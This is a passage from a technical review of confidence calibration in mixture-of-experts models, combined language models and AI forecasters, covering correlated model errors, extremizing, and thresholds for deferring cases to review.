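| Distribution of scores | 74.0% | 1.5% | 80.2% | 1.4% | 80.0% | 5.4% |
| Random selection, predicted temperature | 73.6% | 5.2% | 81.8% | 2.2% | 79.8% | 6.0% |

The distribution of scores gave the lowest ECE for all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Plain dropout on the router, a simpler method, achieved about nine tenths of the improvement in ECE for Granite and a little over half for Qwen and DeepSeek.

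The method sometimes causes a larger drop in accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, it cut Granite's ECE from 18.3% to 2.2% but lowered its accuracy from 55.0% to 49.4%. Qwen's accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points on the same dataset.

Some of the baseline figures are odd. One maximum calibration error is 1.462, although the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 1. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the ordinary Qwen model had an accuracy of 87.2% and an ECE of 27.4%. Mean confidence can't exceed 100%, which is only 12.8 points above that accuracy, so at least 7 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of ordinary routers as overconfident.

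### Uncertainty in the experts

Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, treat the experts' weights as uncertain and leave the router unchanged. After ordinary fine-tuning, they fit a normal distribution around the weights in the second layer of each expert. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights would have less effect on the fit to the training data. For each question, the method calculates how much this uncertainty could change the logits.

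On OpenBookQA, the method cut ECE from 16.1% to 5.8% for Qwen and from 16.4% to 5.9% for DeepSeek, compared with 13.3% and 13.6% for deep ensembles. Applying the same technique to LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods train, gave 6.4% and 6.8%. But on the general-knowledge test MMLU, the method raised DeepSeek's ECE from 10.1% to 11.5%, although the paper's text describes it as best on every benchmark.

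The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the margins of error are largely identical for the two language models, which would be very unlikely if they came from separate experiments.

### Does top-K routing cause overconfidence?

Li and Wicker take the baseline's high ECE as confirmation that ordinary top-K routers tend to be overconfident. Their best evidence comes from a version of Granite without task-specific fine-tuning. When they made expert selection slightly random in a single middle or late layer, ECE fell and accuracy held steady.

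This shows that randomness in the router can reduce overconfidence, but not that the router caused the overconfidence. Temperature scaling also reduces overconfidence, whatever its source. Dialameh and colleagues lowered ECE on most tests without changing top-K selection, and their adapter results suggest that the uncertainty needn't be in the experts either.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a dense model on the same questions, but neither language-model study includes one. Fine-tuning could explain much of the error. Li and Wicker started from instruction-tuned models and trained them for three passes over a few thousand questions. If Granite's ECE of 25.2% on OpenBookQA was all overconfidence, its mean confidence was 99.8%. We would expect a model that has overfitted its training set to be nearly certain on almost every question. Instruction tuning also sharply raised the ECE of the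 dense models that Hu and colleagues tested.

The new routers were also trained for up to ten further passes through the data with everything else frozen, stopping early when log loss on held-out questions stopped improving. This extra training partly recalibrates the model, an advantage the ordinary router didn't have. The obvious control is to fit one temperature to the finished model's answer logits. Li and Wicker's fixed-temperature baseline changes the router's scores instead, so their results don't show how much of the improvement this simpler fix would have achieved.

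Allingham and colleagues did include matched dense models, and on ImageNet the ECE of the dense and mixture-of-experts models differed by at most 1.3 points. They also varied the number of experts per patch. If discarding experts caused overconfidence, keeping more should reduce it. In the base model with 32-pixel patches, ECE was 2.9% with one expert, 3.3% with two, 3.4% with four and 2.8% with eight. Top-K routing may contribute a little to overconfidence in some models, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it causes errors of 13 to 25 points. Image classifiers could differ from language models in this respect, so the missing dense comparison matters.

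### Router entropy as a warning

The entropy of a router's probabilities, which is low when they concentrate on one expert and high when they spread over many, is an unreliable measure of the model's uncertainty. High entropy shows only that several experts scored about equally, not that the input is unfamiliar, and the choice between them may not matter if their outputs would be similar. The model can also be wrong when entropy is low. For example, a router can send every medical question to the same expert with near-certainty while the model gets half of them wrong.

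In the driving experiments, the gate's entropy was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Li and Wicker found a weak signal in language models. They fine-tuned the models on OpenBookQA and used AUROC, where 50% is chance, to measure how well different signals separated its questions from those of four other tests.

| Signal, averaged over four tests | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
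| Entropy of the ordinary router | 65.2% | 67.7% | 63.7% |
| Total variance of the distribution of scores | 74.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Entropy after dividing by the predicted temperature | 74.3% | 77.3% | 72.9% |
| Predicted temperature alone | 50.9% | 53.3% | 55.9% |

Most of the improvement came from distant subjects. With Granite, the variance signal scored 84.4% on medical questions and 83.4% on law. On an easy set of science questions it scored 60.9%, slightly below the ordinary router's 61.2%.

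These tests measure whether a question comes from a different source, not whether the answer is wrong. A model can answer an unfamiliar law question correctly and a familiar science question incorrectly. The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, the entropy of the model's own answer probabilities. Anyone planning to use router signals to decide which cases need review would first have to check that they provide information beyond that entropy.

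### Disagreement between experts

Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, use router concentration and expert disagreement to decide how many experts to run. Their method adds experts in order of router weight until the combined weight passes a threshold, then adds up to two more if the selected experts' outputs differ. They measure disagreement as the weighted variance of those outputs divided by their average squared size. They also combine this measure with router entropy to produce a warning score for unfamiliar inputs.

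The paper reports that the score raised AUROC for unfamiliar inputs from 64.0% to 66.8% but didn't improve ECE. It also reports a much higher ECE for a dense fine-tuned model than for mixtures of adapters, which would be evidence against routing as the cause of overconfidence. But the paper's numbers aren't reliable enough to support either finding. Real measurements would vary across models and tasks, yet one baseline, DoRA, beats another, LoRA, by exactly 0.6 points in all 24 comparisons.

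The idea also has a problem that better data wouldn't fix. Saliencro and colleagues treat the selected experts as members of an ensemble, but training an ordinary sparse layer only requires the weighted sum of the experts' outputs to be useful. If the next layer needs activations of (2, 2), two equally weighted experts can output (4, 0) and (0, 4), which average to (2, 2) but differ greatly even though the answer is not in doubt. The networks trained on averaged logits had a similar weakness.

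Allingham and colleagues tried making a separate prediction from each selected expert in the last MoE layer instead of combining the experts' contributions. With two experts, ECE fell from 3.3% to 2.4%, but the error rate rose from 16.8% to 17.2%. The two predictions barely differed, with a divergence of 0.032, compared with 0.217 for an efficient ensemble that also made two. Agreement between such similar predictions is weak evidence that the answer is right.

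Disagreement between experts is more informative when each expert has learned to give a full answer. When Pavlitska and colleagues corrupted the driving images with noise, blur and similar damage, the variance of the two experts' predictions separated reliable regions from unreliable ones better than the mixture's other uncertainty measures did. On undamaged images it was consistently the worst calibrated measure, so an operator could use it to rank cases for checking but not as a probability of error.

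## Studies of combined language models and forecasters

A classifier gives a probability to each answer on a fixed list, but a language model writes text, so anyone combining several language models must first choose which numbers to combine.

### What there is to average

| What is combined | How it becomes a confidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the models' probabilities for each next token, then multiply along the answer | The models must share a vocabulary |
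| Answer-option probabilities | Average the probabilities of the letters A to D | Needs a fixed list of answers |
| Stated confidence | Average the figures the models give when asked | The figures may not match the token probabilities |
| Repeated samples | Count how often the same answer comes up | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |

The probability of a written answer depends on its wording. Ten tokens with a probability of 95% each have a joint probability of 60%, and a longer phrasing of the same fact would have a lower one. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) therefore average the log-probabilities over the length of the answer. They then subtract the score that the same answer gets with an empty question, because some answers are common whatever the question. The resulting score is not a probability of being right,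 so they fit a calibration map on held-out data to convert it into one.

Counting how often an answer appears among a model's samples measures confidence without access to the model's internals, but the measure is coarse when there are only a few samples. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it in all of eight samples 43% of the time, and its measured confidence will then be 100%.

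A trained combiner can use several of these signals at once. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained one on features that included the similarity between three models' answers, the models' stated confidence and their token probabilities. The combiner was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best single model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, with lower Brier scores. The features that measured agreement mattered most. The test was small, with 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the combiner used 3,200 questions with known answers for training and validation.

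### One model, several prompts

An early approach avoided the cost of several models by asking one model the same question in different ways. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, varied the wording of the prompt and the worked examples in it, using Google's Flan-T5. They compared three ways of combining the resulting probabilities. These are the ECE figures when they varied both wording and examples:

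| Task and method | No ensemble | Majority vote | Mean probability | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, examples only | 27.1% | 27.8% | 23.7% | 16.0% |
| Hate speech, fine-tuned | 25.1% | 24.6% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Party manifestos, examples only | 47.6% | 48.0% | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| Party manifestos, fine-tuned | 22.9% | 23.0% | 19.2% | 12.4% |

The majority vote barely improved calibration because its confidence was the average of only the predictions that chose the winning label. This leaves out the predictions that disagreed, which would have lowered the confidence.

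The maximum rule takes the highest probability any prompt gives each label and rescales the results to sum to 1. It softens predictions even when the prompts agree on the leading label. If one prompt gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, averaging gives the leading label 0.80, while the maximum rule gives it 0.75. This softening helps a badly overconfident model but would make a calibrated one underconfident.

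Li and colleagues report an average ECE reduction of 43%, but some of their baselines look wrong. For one baseline on a two-label film-review task, they report an ECE of 90.7% and an accuracy of 94.7%. Confidence in the top-ranked of two labels can't fall below 50%, so the ECE at that accuracy can be at most about 53%.

### The jury study

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested whether a group of models can be used to identify which of its members to trust, without the correct answers. They used nine small models of up to 3 billion parameters and 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics. Each model answered every question eight times.

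Their method assumes that model i gives the true answer with a fixed probability πᵢ, its reliability, and otherwise picks evenly among the other m candidate answers. It then alternates between two estimates:

1. Start by giving every model the same reliability.
2. For each question, use the reliabilities to work out how probable each candidate answer is.
3. Set each model's new reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
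4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reliabilities settle, then keep them fixed for new questions.

The method assigns a high reliability, πᵢ, to a model whose answers often match those of the other models. It then weights each model's answers by ln(πᵢ m / (1 − πᵢ)), where m is the number of wrong options. With four options, a reliability of 0.75 gives a weight of 2.20, 0.40 gives 0.69, and 0.25, the rate of guessing, gives zero. The weakest model in the group had a fitted reliability of 0.23, so the method treated its choice of an answer as slight evidence against that answer.

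| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% |
| Plain average of the models' answer shares | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weighted average, reliabilities from correct answers | 76.2% |
| Weighted average, reliabilities from agreement (the jury) | 76.9% |

The jury's small lead over the version that used correct answers is within the noise once the analysis accounts for refitting both methods, so using the correct answers brought no measurable benefit. Most of the jury's lead over the best single model came from mathematics, where it gained 20 points. It only matched that model on the science and common-sense questions, which made up three quarters of the test.

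The jury's probabilities were far worse than its answers. Its mean confidence was 99.1% and its ECE was 22.3%, almost exactly the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Rozza and colleagues conclude that the probabilities need to be recalibrated before anyone uses them as a confidence score.

Much of the overconfidence arises because the method treats the eight samples as separate pieces of evidence, although on multiple-choice questions they are all draws from one distribution that the model computed in a single pass. With one model that has a reliability of 0.60 and a question with four options, each sample multiplies the odds for its answer by 4.5, so eight matching samples give that answer a probability of 99.998%. Counting them as one piece of evidence gives 60%, which is the model's actual reliability.

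Rozza and colleagues also ran the version that counts each model once:

| | Eight pieces of evidence per model | One piece per model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 76.7% |
| Mean confidence | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| ECE | 22.3% | 15.5% |
| Log loss | 4.97 | 0.98 |

Assigning 25% to each option of a four-option question, as one would with no information, gives a log loss of 1.39. The jury's default probabilities had a higher log loss than this, even though its top answer was right three times in four.

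The remaining 15 points of overconfidence are what we would expect from treating the models' answers as independent. Under that assumption, when three models with a reliability of 0.60 agree on one of four options, the combined probability of that option is 96.8%. If the models had all learned the same thing from the same text, the correct probability would be 60%.

Five of the nine models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but models from different families also tended to make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, pairs from the same family gave the same wrong answer 10.3 percentage points more often than chance, and pairs from different families did so 11.6 points more often. Removing related models from the group would therefore not have made the remaining models' errors independent.

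Rozza and colleagues tried to model the shared errors with an extension that adds a "lure" to each question, a wrong answer that several models may choose. With repeated samples, the extension lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when each family had its own lure and by 0.4 points when the whole group shared one. They report only accuracy for this extension, so it may still have improved the probabilities.

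A simpler fix is to tune the number of pieces of evidence per model on held-out labelled questions. Once the reliabilities are fixed, changing this number rescales all the log-probabilities without changing the top answer, so it works exactly like a temperature. The number matters more while the method is still estimating the reliabilities. With one piece of evidence per model, the estimates collapsed in 58 of 84 groups of three models, and accuracy in those groups averaged 15.8%. It therefore makes sense to estimate the reliabilities with all eight pieces per model and soften the probabilities afterwards.

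### How often models make the same mistake

Larger surveys show that shared errors are common well beyond these nine models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
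|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

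In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Comparing models' shared errors with random choice can overstate how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracted 76% of mistaken answers, two models with nothing in common would still agree 60% of the time when both were wrong. Matching errors therefore don't prove that two models learned from the same text. The cause doesn't matter to someone deciding how far to trust an answer the models agree on.

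Two separate things weaken the evidence. Models may fail on the same questions, and they may then choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions:

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 33% | 98.0% |
| 4% | 60% | 96.4% |
| 12% | 60% | 90.9% |
| 12% | 87% | 87.3% |

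In the last row, agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 87%. Independence would have raised it to 98%, so an operator who assumed independence would expect 2 errors in 100 agreed answers but get about 13.

Some projects treat an answer as correct when several models agree on it. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether passages in company accounts met particular accounting rules. The three models agreed on 56% of about 20,000 cases, and the researchers used those answers as the correct labels. People checked only the disputed cases. On these, majority voting scored 14.6 points below a classifier trained on the human labels, and the best single model scored 10.4 points below it. Because nobody checked the agreed answers, the study can't measure how often all three models were wrong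 together.

### Confidence after a debate

Elahi and colleagues measured how much an agreement between two models should count. In their setting, two language models answer a question, read each other's reasoning once and answer again. This gives four answers, each with a confidence. They tested 30 pairs of open models on five tasks, from reading comprehension to detecting hate speech. Their main rule has three steps:

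1. Calibrate each model's confidence on held-out questions.
2. For each model, keep the second answer only if the debate raised its logit by more than a fitted threshold. Otherwise keep the first.
3. If the two surviving answers agree, add their logits. If they differ, take the more confident answer and subtract the other's logit.

Suppose the surviving confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, which are odds of 4 to 1 and about 2.33 to 1. If the two forecasts agree, multiplying the odds gives about 9.33 to 1, or a confidence of 0.90. If they disagree, dividing the larger odds by the smaller gives about 1.71 to 1, or 0.63.

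Adding logits assumes independent evidence, so Elahi and colleagues also multiplied the combined logit by a discount w, fitted on held-out data. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two models that favor the same answer with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 have a combined confidence of 0.81, barely more than the first model's 0.8. In the formula for pooling correlated forecasts, a discount of 0.65 corresponds to two forecasters whose signals have a correlation of about 0.54.

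Dependence may not be the only reason for the discount. When the answers differ, the formula leaves out the possibility that both are wrong, which can happen when a question has more than two options. If two independent models with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 choose different answers out of four, and wrong answers are equally common, the first is right 57% of the time, not the 63% the formula gives. But the discount also improved calibration on the yes-or-no tasks, so this flaw can't account for all of it.

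The table averages the results over the five tasks, with confidence taken from token probabilities:

| Rule | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, then use the better model's answer | 2.9% | 0.221 |
| Debate only when the models disagree | 6.2% | 0.213 |
| Weighted vote over all four answers | 19.5% | 0.252 |
| Main rule, logits added | 10.0% | 0.215 |
| Main rule, with the discount | 5.5% | 0.206 |

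A single model's calibrated answer had the lowest ECE, because nothing changed its confidence after calibration. But the discounted rule had the best Brier score, since the second model's answer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The discount corrected only the scale of the confidence scores and left their ranking almost unchanged. The weighted vote's confidence gave the best ranking on college-level science questions, but its raw probabilities were badly calibrated nearly everywhere.

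The debate seems to have contributed little. In Elahi and colleagues' results, the median difference between fusing the models' first answers without debate and fusing with debate was only 0.08 points in their ranking measure with token probabilities, and 0.45 points with stated confidence, although they write that fusion without debate was much less effective. Plain debate also reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 3 to 8 points on four of the five tasks. Asking each of two models once and fusing their answers can therefore give most of the improvement in confidence.

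### Human forecasters

By contrast, averages of human forecasts tend to be underconfident because the forecasters may have different information. Two people predicting an election, for example, may have read different polls or noticed different things in the same article. Satopää and Ungar point out that the median is also underconfident. Extremizing helped human crowds in tournament studies such as Baron and colleagues', and it improved a weighted average in all of Satopää and Ungar's own examples, synthetic and real.

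### AI forecasters

Builders of AI forecasters adopted the same correction, usually as Platt scaling:

corrected logit = a × logit(p) + b

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search for information and forecast separately, a supervisor agent looks into their disagreements, and Platt scaling adjusts the final probability. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds of a forecast by a slope a and adds a constant b. A slope above 1 extremizes forecasts and a slope below 1 softens them, while b moves every forecast towards "yes" or "no". The system's developers found that its forecasts were too close to 50% before this adjustment, which they call essential. They also prove that Platt scaling is equivalent to a certain class of extremizing methods.

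Tournament results mostly support recalibration. *AI Forecasting in 2026: What 11 Analyses Say* reports that recalibration improved bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for AI bots. The same review cites a system by Phan and colleagues whose score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots average several forecasts and then recalibrate.

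A gain from Platt scaling doesn't show that the forecasts were too timid, because the method also helps when the fitted slope is below 1 or when only b needs to change. These summaries don't give the fitted values. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits the correction to all forecasts except the one under test, but forecasts made on other dates for the same question can stay in the fitting data. The paper warns that the resulting estimates may be optimistic.

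*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) extremized an AI ensemble's mean forecast by a fixed amount, multiplying its logit by √3, following earlier work on AI forecasters. This turns 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.90 into 0.98. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Extremizing also made the forecasts less consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and the squared error on this test rose by 61%. Extremizing can magnify such contradictions. For example, if a system gives an event 0.70 and its opposite 0.50, the sum exceeds 1 by 0.20. Multiplying the log odds by √3 changes the probabilities to 0.81 and 0.50, and the excess grows to 0.31.

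A fixed slope could also fail if the models share a bias towards "yes". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and all three overestimated the probability of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. If a group of models gives 0.55 to events that happen 40% of the time, extremizing moves the forecast to 0.59, further from the truth. Averaging the three models can't remove a bias they share, so correcting it requires the intercept b rather than a larger slope.

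Spiro also found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 and concluded that they amount to "a single oracle with noise". This figure overstates how alike the models are, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and sharing the same outcome raises the correlation. Even two forecasters whose signals are independent and each right 80% of the time have an error correlation of 0.64 on this measure. Spiro compares the models' correlation with one of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a different study. Measuring both groups on the same questions would show how much more alike the models are.

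Many winning bots also cap their forecasts, keeping them within fixed limits. Near the ends of the scale, capping does the opposite of extremizing, and it limits the damage from one confident mistake. In an autumn 2025 survey of bots, capping was the practice that best distinguished the stronger winners from the weaker ones, with a correlation of 0.48. In the spring 2026 survey, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, the correlation between capping and score was −0.03 across 41 bots, so capping evidently does not reliably improve scores.

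Adding more bots to a team doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. The larger team included many weaker bots, so the result reflects the bots' quality as well as their similarity to one another. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that it helps to choose members that are both accurate and different from one another. When drawing five forecasts from five models, the best mix took two from one model, one each from three others and none from the fifth.

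### Why two crowds may need opposite corrections

The factor γ in the formula for pooling correlated forecasts is right only for calibrated members. If every member's logits are too large by a factor c, the best multiplier for the mean logit becomes γ/c. The following constructed crowds each have ten members and a mean logit that converts to a forecast of 80%:

| Crowd | Signal correlation | γ | c | Best multiplier | Corrected forecast |
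|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied information, calibrated | 0.3 | 2.70 | 1 | 2.70 | 98% |
| Varied information, overconfident | 0.3 | 2.70 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 92% |
| Near-identical, overconfident | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 73% |
| Near-identical, hedging | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.6 | 1.83 | 93% |

The members of the second and third crowds are equally overconfident, but the second crowd's average needs sharpening and the third's needs softening. The second and fourth crowds need almost the same multiplier, for different reasons. The second crowd's members are varied, and averaging their forecasts fails to add up their separate evidence. The fourth crowd's members are nearly identical and each is underconfident, so a single member would need nearly the same correction.

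Differences in how much models hedge may explain why results for AI forecasters conflict. Extremizing helps when the pool consists of copies of one model that hedges, but the same factor can be wrong for a different model or prompt. A builder can separate the model's hedging from the effect of pooling by fitting one slope to a single model's forecasts and another to the pool's. If the slopes are nearly equal, the pool is adding little information, and sampling the same model more often won't justify more confidence.

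Human crowds' forecasts could become less varied if many people consult the same few models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the forecasts that the models later produced, but movement towards the true outcomes accounted for the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered skilled forecasters at a time when few of them can have relied on such tools.

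## What averaging does to decisions about when to defer

An operator who sends some of a model's answers to a person or a stronger model must choose how confident the model has to be for its answer to stand. The choice depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose an error costs E, a review costs R and reviewers are always right. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)E on average, and accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

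p > 1 − R/E

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the model should defer when its confidence is below 0.9. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who derived the best rules for trading errors against rejected cases.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer has probability e of getting the case wrong, the expected loss from a review is R + eE, and the threshold drops to 1 − R/E − e. With e = 0.05, it drops from 0.9 to 0.85. When the reviewer is another model, e can be much larger, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another.

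### Ranking and calibration

The formula works only if p is the true frequency of right answers at that confidence, so an operator with a fixed threshold needs calibrated confidence. An operator with a fixed review budget only needs the confidence figures to put cases in the right order. For example, a clinic whose radiologists can check 300 scans a day sends them the 300 with the lowest confidence, and it doesn't matter if all the figures are too high or too low, as long as the order is right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibrating confidence with an increasing function doesn't change which cases are accepted at any budget.

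With two classes, temperature scaling is such a function. If Δ is the gap between the two logits, confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), which rises with Δ at any temperature. With more classes, confidence depends on the gaps to all the other answers, and a change of temperature can reverse the order of two inputs. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
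|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

They argue that such swaps are very rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument understates the problem, since the order stays reversed at every temperature above the crossing point, which is about 1.7 here. Still, in their experiments on photographs, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE and left the ranking largely unchanged, which supports the practical conclusion.

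Other calibration methods can do more harm. Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same confidence, so an operator can only choose at random which of them to defer. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular calibration methods, including training with mixup or label smoothing, made right and wrong answers harder to separate. They explain that these methods often match average confidence to accuracy by lowering the confidence of right answers too.

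### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how good a ranking is at every level of coverage. Coverage is the share of cases the model handles itself, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, one accepts cases from most to least confident and records the risk at each step. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower values are better.

A perfect ranking would place every right answer above every wrong one. A model that is right 80% of the time could then handle 80% of cases without an error. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real models fall short of this ideal.

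The two-signal forecasters show how much averaging can improve the curve without improving accuracy. One forecaster alone gives every case a confidence of 0.80, so the ranking is arbitrary and the risk is 20% at any coverage. The average of two independent forecasters is also right 80% of the time, but it ranks the cases where they agree above the others. Its risk is 5.9% up to a coverage of 68% and then climbs to 20%. AURC falls from 0.200 to 0.084.

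Some papers count errors as a share of all cases instead of accepted ones. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) calls a deferral rule safe if the share of all cases that are accepted and answered wrongly stays within a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, a rule that accepts half the cases can be wrong on up to 10% of those.

### A thousand cases at a threshold of 0.9

Suppose an operator uses the two forecasters on 1,000 cases and reviews any case with confidence below 0.9. The table gives losses in units of one review, and each error counts as ten.

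| Signals and method | Confidence | Handled | Errors expected | Errors made | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, probabilities averaged | 0.80 or 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Independent, average recalibrated | 0.941 or 0.50 | 680 | 40 | 40 | 720 |
| Shared, probabilities averaged | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Shared, logits added | 0.941 | 1,000 | 59 | 200 | 2,000 |

When the signals are independent, the plain average never reaches the threshold, so all 1,000 cases go to review. Recalibrating the average lets the operator accept the 680 cases where the forecasters agree, with about 40 errors, and cuts the total cost by 28%.

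If both forecasters see the same signal, adding their logits raises every confidence to 0.941. The operator then accepts all 1,000 cases, expecting about 59 errors but getting 200. Those errors cost twice as much as reviewing every case would.

When the number of reviews is fixed at 320, the plain average of independent forecasts does as well as the recalibrated one, because both give the lowest confidence to the 320 cases where the forecasts disagree. If the forecasts share the same signal, every case has the same confidence, so recalibration doesn't help. Reviewing 320 cases chosen at random then leaves about 136 errors among the other 680.

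### Why thresholds don't carry over

A threshold that suits one model can be wrong for an ensemble of similar models, because the same averaged confidence means something different when more members contribute to it. With independent forecasters who each give 0.80 to the outcome their signal points to, 1,000 cases divide as follows:

| Forecasters averaged | Cases at 0.80 | Right among these | Other cases | Right among these |
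|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% | none | – |
| 2 | 680 | 94.1% | 320 at 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 520 | 98.5% | 480 at 0.60 | 80% |

An operator who is content with answers that are right 80% of the time could set a confidence threshold of 0.80 for one forecaster and accept every answer. If the operator kept that threshold after adding two more forecasters, 480 cases would go to review, even though their answers would be right just as often as the ones the operator used to accept.

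Thresholds also don't transfer between models. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, found that token probabilities differ so much between language models that some models dominate when the probabilities are compared directly. They standardised each model's confidence, using its mean and spread on training data, before comparing models.

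Even the same training recipe can produce different thresholds. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to judge whether a thyroid lump was malignant (*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*). They repeated the procedure on five overlapping splits of 5,000 images, each time choosing thresholds on 400 held-out images. The probability needed to recommend a biopsy ranged from 0.55 to 0.92, and the share of test images sent to a radiologist ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%.

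Low error targets are especially hard to meet. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports that test error missed low targets by a larger percentage of the target than high ones. This is because chance has a larger relative effect when there are fewer errors. Among 1,000 accepted cases, a 10% error rate means about 100 errors, give or take 9. A 1% rate means about 10, give or take 3, so chance alone can change the measured rate by a third.

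### Members that are unsure and members that conflict

Two cases can have the same averaged confidence for different reasons. Suppose an ensemble of five networks answers two yes-or-no questions:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for "yes" | 0.60 from all five | 0.98 from three, 0.03 from two |
| Averaged probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.673 | 0.673 |
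| Members' mean entropy | 0.673 | 0.113 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.560 |

The last two rows add up to the one above them, by the entropy identity. Researchers call the members' own uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and their disagreement epistemic, meaning it comes from what the models haven't learned.

The distinction can help an operator decide where to send a case. A stronger model may settle Case B, where the networks have learned conflicting rules. If the input in Case A doesn't contain the answer, a stronger model may do no better, and the operator may need another test or a better photograph. McAfee and Barnes give the example of El Niño forecasts made through the northern spring, which are hard for every known model. Low confidence in such a forecast doesn't imply that a better-informed one exists.

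Their experiment supports this reading of disagreement. They trained three ensembles on simulated climates starting in 1850 and ending in 1949, 2024 or 2098, then tested all three on the earliest period. The members disagreed less when they had more training data, as expected if disagreement reflects what the models haven't learned.

As a way of finding errors, however, disagreement alone does poorly. Sadib and colleagues compared three ways of ranking their ultrasound images:

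| Ranking by | AURC | Images sent to review | Malignant images with a "no biopsy" suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (entropy) | 0.045 | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.036 | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Averaged confidence | 0.031 | 32.3% | 0.14% |

If all five networks give "malignant" a probability of 0.55, their disagreement is zero, so ranking by disagreement places the image among the safest even though the ensemble is close to guessing. With two classes, averaged confidence ranks cases the same way as the entropy of the average, so it reflects both each member's uncertainty and the disagreement between members. The full triage policy partly corrected the weakness of ranking by disagreement by also reviewing images with middling probabilities, which is why the review rates are so similar.

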